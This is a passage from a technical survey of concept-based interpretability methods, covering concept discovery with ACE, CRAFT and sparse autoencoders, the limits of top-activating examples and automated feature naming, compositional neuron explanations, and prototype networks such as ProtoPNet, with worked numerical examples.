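According to Ghorbani and colleagues, earlier layers are better for measuring the similarity of colours and textures, and later layers for that of objects. In the last layers, though, the activations for images of the same class become more and more alike and concepts blend together, which is why CRAFT has a recursive step. A bed direction and a window direction may have merged there into a single "bedroom" direction. We would then see a group of patches with both objects, but could not tell from that layer how the network combined them.

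Cutting a headboard out of a photograph also removes its context, such as the window beside it. If the network responds to headboards differently when there is a window nearby, activations from the isolated patch won't show it. ACE's grey filling distorts the activations further, because the network never trained on segments surrounded by grey. Yeh and colleagues avoid cutting by reading the activations at each position of the intact image. But in the network they use as an illustration, each position responds to a square of 164 × 164 pixels out of 224 × 224, more than half of the photograph, so a patch can again contain several objects.

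ACE and CRAFT both take their patches from images of one class, so their explanations tend to leave out evidence against that class. If a toilet makes the bedroom classifier reject a photograph, hardly any of the photographs it accepts will contain toilets, and so there will be no group of toilet patches.

### Sparse dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents CRAFT with the same three components as before: recursion, Sobol importance and maps that locate a concept in an image. Much of the newer work is about the factorisation step. Fel and colleagues already described NMF as learning a dictionary, that is, a set of directions from which to rebuild every activation vector. NMF uses far fewer directions than the layer has activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses far more, on the theory that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. *Agentic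 Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form for language models, which researchers also apply to vision:

c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc).

Here x is an activation vector, c lists the amount of each feature, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. W_enc, b_enc and b_dec are learned weights and offsets. A second matrix rebuilds x from c. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the amounts in c, so that only a few features are active for any input.

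This penalty can favor a separate feature for a combination of concepts, even if the network just adds up two independent contributions. For example, the crop of a bed under a window is (3, 2, 2). If all directions have length 1 and the penalty is the sum of the amounts, describing the crop as bed plus window gives a penalty of √10 + √5 ≈ 5.40. A separate feature for "bed under a window" gives a penalty of only √17 ≈ 4.12, so the SAE may learn that feature if the combination is common enough. A group of patches that all show beds under windows is therefore weak evidence that the network treats the combination in a special way.

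By 2026 researchers were questioning whether SAE features match visual concepts at all. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues, as its title says, that SAEs break visual concepts up because they treat features as independent. The sum of the amounts does ignore which features tend to occur together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) deals with concepts that form a curved surface in latent space, as an object seen from every angle might, and that a single direction would capture poorly. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines how interpretable SAEs for vision are, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses human annotations as the standard. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) turns to sparse coding, an older form of dictionary learning, to get more consistent concepts.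 *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) continues the work on completeness. It is therefore too early to treat SAEs as a settled replacement for NMF.

### A display without combinations

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool that lets people without machine-learning expertise browse concepts from ACE and their TCAV scores. It organised 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes. Ten participants, nine of them computer science students, generally found it easy to use, although some got stuck on groups of patches with no recognisable theme. Several asked questions that the tool couldn't answer. One wanted to know why the letters "police" counted against a police van, and another why an image was misclassified even though its concepts had strongly positive scores.

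Huang and colleagues named studying how concepts interact as a logical next step. In their example, the tool shows that "snowy background" and "white fur" both have a positive influence on the white wolf class, but it can't show whether the two together make the prediction more likely than one of them alone. They planned to borrow from VRX, a method that learns a graph of relations between pairs of concepts. VRX has to train a separate graph for each class, which they considered too slow for an interactive tool.

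## Reading a neuron or feature from the examples that activate it most

ACE and CRAFT start from a class and look for the concepts that matter for it. Researchers can also start from a single unit inside the network, display the examples that activate it most, often the top ten, and name what they have in common.

Units in many image networks have an activation at each position, so the display can also highlight the part of the photograph where the activation is high. For a language model, the examples are snippets of text, and the display highlights tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model takes as input.

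A unit whose top photographs all show windows with curtains may respond to windows, to curtains, or only to both together. We also know nothing yet about photographs further down the list or outside the dataset.

### The BERT illusion

BERT is a language model that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 activations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through it from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron in the final layer, they could then list the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

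The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset, although the network was the same. The top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, including one by Johnny Cash. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, characters were taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each list looked coherent on its own, so anyone who saw only the Quora sentences would conclude that the neuron responds to song titles.

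To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators examined lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists but in only 14% of the random ones. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The researchers also made lists for random directions in latent space, which mix all 768 activations in arbitrary proportions, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these. A coherent top ten is therefore little evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own, since arbitrary mixtures of neurons produce one about as often.

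Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences has its own region of latent space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that resemble each other, and these neighbours differ between collections. A few outliers also recur across the top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora sentences most distant from the rest filled 48% of the places, and a question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in 56 lists. But removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

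Some of BERT's neurons do track something consistent. For 1.9% of the neuron–word pairs the researchers tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose, in all four collections. Such a consistent trend would almost never occur by chance. But the researchers found these trends by dividing the whole range of activations into fifths, not by looking at the top ten examples.

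### Units with several meanings, and the middle of the range

Even within one dataset, a unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The ten examples that activate it most may show a mixture of these things, or only the one that produces the highest activations.

In a made-up collection of 1,000 photographs, our unit has an activation of about 10 on each of 20 photographs of curtained windows, about 4 on each of 300 photographs of framed pictures, and zero on the rest. The top ten photographs all show curtained windows. The classifier's next step multiplies every activation by the same weight, so the unit's total contribution is proportional to 20 × 10 = 200 for the windows and 300 × 4 = 1,200 for the pictures. The top ten photographs therefore leave out the framed pictures, which account for six-sevenths of its total contribution.

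Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one response to polysemantic units. They describe each activation vector using a few features from a very large set. Researchers can interpret each feature from its top-activating examples, as they would a neuron.

This doesn't solve the problem with the middle of the range. A simple remedy is to divide the range of activations into bands and show a few examples from each, along with some on which the unit doesn't fire. For the unit above, framed pictures would then fill one of the bands. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared several ways of choosing the examples for SAE features. Names based only on the top examples were often concise and fitted those examples, but failed to cover the rest of the range. Random sampling from all activating examples gave better coverage, but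 the names sometimes fitted the top examples less well. Sampling equally from every tenth of the range could produce names too broad to mean anything. Such a name may be accurate for a feature with no single theme, but this sampling can also hide a clear theme among weak activations.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares ways of explaining visual features with images. A language model is given an explanation of a feature and predicts which of two new images activates the feature more. The explanation contains either the top-activating images alone, those images plus the ones with the lowest activations, or the top images plus versions of them reconstructed with the feature amplified and suppressed.

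### Names written by a language model

An SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to name. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 snippets for each feature, with the activating tokens emphasised. From snippets containing words such as "return", "retreat" and "go back", the model produced a label about directional movement that often indicates a return or reversal. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

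A second language model then tests the name. In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the model predicts the activation at every token from the name alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, it only decides whether a snippet activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a snippet with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the name. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that switching to detection and open models made scoring about 150 times cheaper.

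These tests penalise different mistakes. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes its labels in a structured language, points out that a label can be too narrow, so that it misses known activating examples, or too broad, so that new examples written to fit it fail to activate the feature. *FADE* (2025) therefore combines four measures, and concludes that methods relying on only one, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

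*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cast doubt on the scores themselves. The study rescored about 250 features per experiment in two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When only the random draw of activating examples changed, the ten best features from one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another on three of the four kinds of score. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so the problem is easy to miss. An average may still be useful, but a single score for a feature's name means little until someone has repeated the test with other examples.

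Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another weakness in a public database's fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the activating snippets had the strongest token exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the name, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the names. The database had not kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, and under a more cautious reconstruction the rule's score fell to 0.880. There was no sign that the language models had used this shortcut, although only a few test items could have revealed it. The result makes a high fuzzing score weaker evidence that a name is good. Names can still carry information. On snippets cut at random places, another scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the correct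 names and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

Human checks are scarce. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts used an interactive tool to judge names for the 16,384 features of one SAE, with examples from four bands of activation. Each expert assigned final labels by hand to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. At the end of their sessions, 45–51% of the features were classed as well explained and 43–46% as noisy, meaning that the examples had no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough because the classifier agreed poorly with a later, more careful labelling of 233 features.

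One of the experts found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's name matched its top examples. The expert noticed the exception only by reading the two lists side by side, because a feature's own list contains only texts on which it fires.

The language model can also test its guesses about a feature instead of naming it in one attempt. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a loop in which agents refine hypotheses about a feature.

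### Formulas as labels

A name in ordinary words often leaves it unclear how its parts combine. If a language model calls a feature "beds and windows", we can't tell whether the feature needs both. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, use logical formulas instead. They extend Network Dissection, a 2017 method that labels each unit with the single concept whose location in images best matches the places where the unit fires. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, they proceed as follows:

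1. Take images in which people have outlined objects, parts and colours. For each concept, such as "water", mark the pixels that belong to it. This is the concept's mask.
2. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels with the highest 0.5% of its activations over the whole dataset. This is the unit's mask.
3. Score every concept by how well the two masks overlap, and keep the ten best.
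4. Extend each of these with AND, OR or AND NOT and one more concept, score the results, and again keep the ten best. Repeat up to a maximum length.

This way of keeping only the best few candidates at each step is called beam search. The overlap score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them. With N for the unit's mask and C for the mask of a concept or formula,

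IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|.

Suppose a unit's mask has 100 pixels. The mask for "water" has 120 pixels, 40 of which are also in the unit's mask. The union has 100 + 120 − 40 = 180 pixels, so the IoU is 40/180 = 0.22. The mask for "river" has 50 pixels, none of which are in the "water" mask, and shares 20 with the unit's mask. The mask for "water OR river" has 170 pixels and shares 60 with the unit's mask, so its IoU is 60/(100 + 170 − 60) = 60/210 = 0.29.

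A third step can raise the score again. Suppose 60 of the 170 pixels are blue and the unit fires on only 5 of those. Then "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers 110 pixels, and the unit fires on 55 of them, for an IoU of 55/155 = 0.35. Mu and Andreas found this formula for a real unit, but the pixel counts here are invented.

A formula such as "water OR river" can include a concept that is not enough on its own to make the unit fire, because adding an OR term raises the IoU whenever the ratio of newly matched pixels to newly mismatched ones is higher than the current IoU. For "river" this ratio is 20/30, well above the current IoU of 0.22. Real scores are much lower. Mu and Andreas report a mean IoU of 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. At 0.059, the score improves even if the unit fires on only 6 pixels of the new concept for every 100 on which it doesn't.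 That is about eleven times the unit's overall rate of firing, so the concept is associated with firing but is far from sufficient for it.

Longer formulas can still correct a misleading label. Network Dissection labeled one unit a bullring detector. The unit's ten-concept formula covered baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, and it raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful combinations didn't look meaningful in words, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which described vertical rails, a concept the dataset had no label for.

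The method has also been applied to a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Some units fired for simple cues, such as the word "man" in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a formula described a unit, the less accurate the network tended to be when that unit fired (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. A unit that is easy to describe therefore does not necessarily help the network get the right answer.

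### Below the highest activations

The 0.5% threshold makes some labels almost impossible to assign. If walls cover 20% of all pixels, even a unit that fires only on walls can't have an IoU above 0.5/20 = 0.025 with "wall". Its best label will probably be a rarer concept that happens to coincide with its highest activations.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means and searched for a separate formula for each. The formulas for the lowest range had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. But for 93% of the units they examined in a scene classifier, the lowest range had an uninformative label such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and got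 such labels for every range. A high IoU may only mean that a formula and a range of activations both cover a large part of the images.

In higher activation ranges, they often found what they call progressive specialisation, in which moderate activations went with general things such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones with more specific objects. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When they counted a unit as having one meaning only if all its labels were related, about 85% of 128 units were polysemantic. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and the criterion is stricter than Mu and Andreas's, which considered only the top of the range. Even so, the strongest examples don't seem enough to summarise most of these units.

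### What beam search misses

Beam search can discard the start of a good formula because it scores badly on its own. Trying every formula would avoid this, but in Mu and Andreas's setting it would take about 280 trillion operations. The method in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* computes an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. It drops the partial formula only if this limit is below a score that another formula is certain to reach. With almost 1,200 overlapping concepts, it took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search.

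In three image networks, beam search failed to find the optimal formula for 9%, 23% and 39% of the units. The optimal formulas increased IoU only slightly, for example from 0.073 to 0.077 on average for the affected units of one network. But most of them contained different concepts from the formulas beam search had found, so a tiny difference in overlap can change which words describe a unit.

Sometimes overlap isn't enough to choose between formulas. For the unit with the formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", beam search had returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which has the same IoU. The two formulas differ only for ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset contains none. The researchers treat the first formula as correct because the second adds an exclusion that no image supports. But the first also implies that the unit would fire on a ball pit in a dining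 room, which is untested. Testing this would require making such an image and running it through the network.

### When a unit fires and what the network does with it

A formula of this kind describes when a unit fires, but not how the output depends on the unit. In the bedroom classifier, for example, a unit in the last layer could match "bed AND window" perfectly and have no effect on the score because its weight is zero.

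Paulo and colleagues found a language-model feature that is easy to describe by its effect on the output, which is to make the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and the detection score for its name was only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore tests a description against both the feature's inputs and its effect on the output. For the first test, a language model writes texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature. For the second, the researchers amplify the feature while the feature's model generates text, and do the same with two random features for comparison.

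Amplifying one feature at a time shows whether it affects the output, but not whether its effect depends on another feature. Suppose an empty room scores 0.1 in the bedroom classifier, and a unit for beds and a unit for windows each add 0.3. Either object alone gives 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, while the two together give 0.7. The classifier therefore needs both objects, although no unit has the label "bed AND window". If each unit added 0.5 instead, either object would be enough. The top-activating photographs and the best formulas for both units could be identical in the two cases.

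## Networks trained to classify by comparison with prototypes

A prototype network computes its scores by comparing the input with stored examples, whereas patches and top-activating examples describe a network from the outside. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. They wanted it to classify birds roughly the way an ornithologist might justify an identification, by pointing out that this bird's head looks like that sparrow's.

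### From patches to a score

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary image classifier. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, these layers produce a grid of 7 × 7 positions, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 activations at each position. Each of the 49 vectors stands for a patch of the photograph. The network also stores ten prototypes per class, which are vectors of the same length. To classify a photograph, it takes these steps:

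1. Compute the squared distance d² between every patch vector and every prototype.
2. Turn each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant.
3. For each prototype, keep only the highest similarity found anywhere in the photograph.
4. For each class, multiply these similarities by the class's weights and add them up.

The similarity is log(1/ε) when a patch and a prototype coincide, and it falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities. A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. The explanation shows both prototypes beside the regions of the photograph that matched them.

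A made-up ProtoPNet that classifies photographs as bedrooms or kitchens illustrates the arithmetic. It has two activations per patch, two prototypes per class and ε = 0.01. The bedroom prototypes are a bed at (0.9, 0.1) and a window at (0.9, 0.9), and the kitchen prototypes are a sink at (0.1, 0.1) and a stove at (0.1, 0.9). The input photograph has four patches: a headboard at (0.8, 0.1), a window at (0.9, 0.7) and two patches of bare wall, both at (0.5, 0.5).

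| Prototype | d² to headboard | d² to window | d² to wall | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | **0.01** | 0.36 | 0.32 | 3.922 |
| Window | 0.65 | **0.04** | 0.32 | 3.035 |
| Sink | 0.49 | 1.00 | **0.32** | 1.386 |
| Stove | 1.13 | 0.68 | **0.32** | 1.386 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the bedroom score is 3.922 + 3.035 = 6.96 and the kitchen score is 2.77, which gives a probability of 0.985 for "bedroom". The sink and stove prototypes add to the kitchen score even though the photograph shows neither object, because the maximum always returns the best available match, however poor.

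### Three stages of training

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while the final weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. The loss combines a penalty for classification errors with two other terms. The cluster cost is the smallest d² between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of its own class, averaged over all photographs. The separation cost is the same quantity for the prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign. The photograph above would contribute 0.01 to the cluster cost and −0.32 to the separation cost. Its cluster cost would still be 0.01 without the window, so matching both of its prototypes gives a bedroom no lower cluster cost than matching only the closer one.

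The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of its class, so that every prototype corresponds to a real patch that a person can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the scores must differ by at least about 13.9, so the theorem probably covers only confident predictions.

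In the last stage of training, only the final weights change. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards 0, because Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a bedroom because it contains nothing typical of kitchens". With the original weights of −0.5, the scores in the example would have been 5.57 and −0.71.

The constraints do not lower accuracy much. On cropped bird photographs, the accuracy of the six ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues trained ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 above that of the same networks without prototypes. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%.

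### What a weighted sum can and can't express

A viewer who has the similarities and weights can calculate the answers to some questions about combinations of concepts. The next table shows the scores when bare wall replaces the bed or the window in the made-up photograph. In the last column, a sink identical to the sink prototype replaces one patch of wall, as might happen in a studio flat, and the kitchen score rises from 2.77 to 5.99.

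| Bedroom objects present | Bedroom score | Probability of "bedroom", no sink | Probability of "bedroom", with sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.77 | 0.500 | 0.038 |
| Window only | 4.42 | 0.839 | 0.172 |
| Bed only | 5.31 | 0.927 | 0.336 |
| Both | 6.96 | 0.985 | 0.724 |

Either object is enough for the network to output "bedroom" when the sink is absent, but both are needed when it is present. The prototypes and weights are the same in the two cases, so a viewer who sees only the bedroom prototypes can't tell which rule applies.

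A bed adds 2.54 to the bedroom score whether or not there is a window, so the two do not interact on that scale. On the probability scale, their interaction is −0.28 without the sink and +0.25 with it.

With ten prototypes per class, a weighted sum often amounts to "enough of these". If every match added 2 points and the rival class started 5 points ahead, any three matches would be enough to win. But a weighted sum can't express "exactly one of two". Suppose a network should answer "bedroom" when it sees either a bed or a window, and "kitchen" when it sees neither or both. Let s be the bedroom score minus the kitchen score when neither object is present, and let b and w be the amounts that the bed and the window add to this difference. The "bedroom" cases require s + b and s + w to be positive, so their sum, 2s + b + w, must be positive. The "kitchen" cases require s and s + b + w to be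 negative, so their sum, which is also 2s + b + w, must be negative. No choice of weights meets both conditions.

Because the score is the maximum over all matches, a second bed raises it only if it matches the prototype better than the first, and the position of a match has no effect.

The limits of the weighted sum apply to combinations of prototypes, and a prototype need not correspond to a single concept, so they are not limits of the whole network. The convolutional layers combine information from a wide area before any comparison, so one prototype may match only where a bed stands under a window. That prototype would require both objects, but its patch would look like any other picture of a bed. With a large enough negative weight on such a prototype, the network could also express "exactly one of two".

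### Decision trees and matched regions

ProtoTree, a later design, replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). In the simplest form, each branching point tests whether the photograph contains a close match to one prototype. Each path to a label is a sequence of these tests, such as "bed present, window absent". A tree can express "a bed or a window, but not both" by testing for the bed first and then for the window on both branches. If several paths lead to "bedroom", the class is an OR of ANDs, and a viewer who knows what each prototype stands for can read the combinations directly from the tree. Paths can also depend on the absence of a match, the kind of reasoning that Chen and colleagues tried to suppress.

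Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, do without learned prototypes and trace regions of a photograph to regions of training images. Their method, COMiX, uses a B-cos network, whose layers together amount to a single matrix for any given input. Each row of the matrix gives the exact contribution of every pixel to one feature. COMiX classifies as follows:

1. Find the training image closest to the photograph across all features, and take its label as a provisional label.
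2. Select the features that carry the most information about that class in the training data.
3. For each selected feature separately, find the training images with the most similar value and count their labels as votes.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

The explanation shows, for each of these features, the region of the photograph and the matching regions of the training images. Sivaprasad and colleagues also tried comparing all the selected features at once. They note that this can improve accuracy, but that the decision then depends on the combination of features instead of on each one separately. However, the standard version also compares all features together in its first step, which determines which features can vote. Part of any joint effect may therefore arise in this first step, which the displayed regions don't cover.

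The paper also claims that its explanations are necessary and sufficient. The sufficiency theorem states that two photographs with the same explanation get the same predictions if every vote agrees with the provisional label. In one of the paper's own examples, a photograph of a Bombay cat matched seven images of Bombay cats and one of a boxer dog, so the theorem's condition isn't met. No single vote is necessary in that example either, because the cat would still win 6 to 2 if one of its votes went to the dog. The paper's only argument for necessity is that the displayed training images are the ones the method used, which is a claim about fidelity.

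COMiX is less accurate than a standard vision transformer on the bird photographs, at 74.1% compared with 79.6%. Its fidelity results are mixed. In the insertion test, which measures how quickly the prediction recovers as pixels are added in order of their supposed importance, COMiX scored 0.737, against 0.495 for the best of six post-hoc methods. In the deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.121, slightly worse than the best of the others at 0.110. The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper, so the comparison is approximate.

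### Does a match mean what it appears to mean?

The best argument for prototype networks, which Chen and colleagues also make, is that they classify using the same comparisons they display as explanations. They also score every photograph for a class with the same prototypes and weights, which therefore provide a global explanation without any sampling of the data.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, lists three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the final layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by construction, but the third is an empirical claim and has drawn most of the criticism.

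Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, investigated whether patches that are close together in ProtoPNet's latent space also look alike to people, and vice versa. In their first experiment, they took correctly classified bird photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then added faint noise, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255, to make the same prototype match another place, such as the stomach. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs. At least one prototype moved in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for another.

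Someone has to compute this noise on purpose, and neural networks in general are vulnerable to such noise. Still, the result shows that a strong match can be meaningless to a person. When Hoffmann and colleagues included adversarial noise in the training, the success rates fell to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

Their second experiment is more worrying because the same thing could happen by accident. They applied strong JPEG compression, which people barely notice, to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species. One network trained on these data reached 80.2% on test photographs with the same compression, but only 44.8% when the test photographs were uncompressed. The prototypes still showed ordinary parts of birds, with no sign that the compression mattered. If most of the bedroom photographs in a training set came from one estate agent's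 website, a headboard prototype could match partly because of how that website stores its images. Randomly compressing all the training photographs raised accuracy on uncompressed images to 76.3% and made the similarities less erratic, though not entirely stable.

Another objection is that the displayed location of a match may leave out parts of the image that contributed to it. To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. This treats each position in the map as a square of 32 × 32 pixels, although the vector at that position usually depends on a much larger area. A rectangle around a headboard may therefore leave out a window that contributed to the match. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme and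 colleagues criticise this display method in both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. According to Schlinge and colleagues, they propose instead using saliency methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed. This would correct the display without changing the classifier, so the objection is less serious than the one about similarity.

Even a correctly located match doesn't show whether the network relied on colour or shape, as with the red, round objects that Poché and colleagues describe. To address this, Nauta and colleagues add a further explanation to the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). Their basic test is to change one property and compute the similarity again. If painting a red headboard blue raised d² from 0.01 to 0.32, the similarity would drop from 3.92 to 1.39, and colour would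 evidently matter. A prototype network thus needs a post-hoc test to explain its comparisons, which weakens the claim that it is interpretable by design.

In response to such criticism, Schlinge and colleagues published a library of 22 metrics for prototype networks, 13 of them new, and applied it to ProtoPNet and two successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They included a dataset with different backgrounds in the training and test photographs to test whether the networks learn prototypes of the animals or of their surroundings. They trace prototypes back to pixels by propagating the similarity through the network instead of enlarging the similarity map. They consider these models not yet reliable enough to help people make decisions, citing confirmation bias and people's difficulty predicting a model's output from its explanation.

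### Splitting prototypes that mix concepts

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) addresses prototypes that respond to several distinct things, such as the heads and throats of birds. It uses PIP-Net, in which each activation at a grid position is itself the match with one prototype, without a stored prototype vector. A softmax makes the activations at each position add up to 1. For each prototype, the network takes the maximum over all positions, as ProtoPNet does. Its final weights are never negative, so a match can only add evidence for a class. Each prototype's explanation consists of the ten patches that activate it most.

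These patches don't always show the same part. Michalski and colleagues measure this with purity, the share of a prototype's top patches that show its most common part. They cite a purity of 0.92 for PIP-Net with one set of convolutional layers and 0.63 with another, so purity depends heavily on the choice of layers.

To find mixed prototypes, the method of Michalski and colleagues looks for separate groups of patches whose members all resemble each other. A user can then confirm that the prototype is inconsistent and assign patches to two concepts, or leave this to the algorithm. The method copies the part of the network that computes the prototype, then trains the original on one concept and the copy on the other, keeping everything else fixed. Finally, it retrains the two prototypes' weights in the last layer. They report more consistent concepts with no loss of accuracy on artificial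 images of birds and on photographs of birds, cars and pets.

Splitting a prototype can change how the network combines concepts. Suppose a prototype with a weight of 1 responds fully to either a head or a throat. A photograph that shows both gets 1 point, the same as a photograph that shows only one, because the network counts only the prototype's strongest response. If the prototype is split into two that each keep a weight of 1, the photograph with both gets 2 points. Retraining the weights may reduce this effect, but unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the network still combines the concepts in the same way. The clearer explanation describes the new network, and understanding the old one would require comparing the two networks on photographs with one concept and photographs with both.

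### How many prototypes guarantee a decision

ProtoPNet's explanation for a photograph usually shows the ten or so prototypes with the highest similarities. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, AAAI 2026) examines whether these are enough to guarantee the decision, meaning that every image that fits the explanation must get the same class. In a list of the top prototypes, the lowest similarity is an upper limit for all prototypes not on the list. To test the list, one gives those other prototypes the similarities within this limit that are worst for the predicted class and checks whether the prediction changes.

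In the made-up photograph without a sink, the top prototype is the bed, at 3.92. If the explanation shows only the bed, the sink and the stove could each be as high as 3.92, which would give the kitchen 7.84 points. The bedroom is guaranteed only 3.92, so the bed alone doesn't guarantee the decision. If the explanation also shows the window, at 3.03, the sink and the stove can reach at most 3.03 each, or about 6.07 together. That is less than the bedroom's 6.96, so the bed and the window are enough to guarantee the decision.

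Real networks need many more prototypes to make a decision certain. Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet for each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. To explain a decision, they added prototypes in order of similarity until the decision was certain.

| Dataset | Initial prototypes | Average number needed | When the prediction is correct | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
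| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On average, ten prototypes are enough only for handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, in the sense that another image could fit the same explanation and get a different class. In their example, a network classifies a bird as a royal penguin, and the explanation consists only of its beak, with a similarity of 8. A second image has the same top match, but the network classifies it as an emperor penguin, by 137 points to 115, because it also strongly matches two emperor penguin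 prototypes.

These numbers may overstate the problem because the worst case can combine similarities that no photograph would produce. For example, a patch very close to the bed prototype can't also be close to the sink prototype if the two prototypes are far apart. Soria and colleagues use such distances to rule out impossible cases. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the average from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7 pairs of a patch and a prototype. For the birds, whose photographs have 49 patches each, the same method needed over 10,000 pairs, too many for anyone to read.

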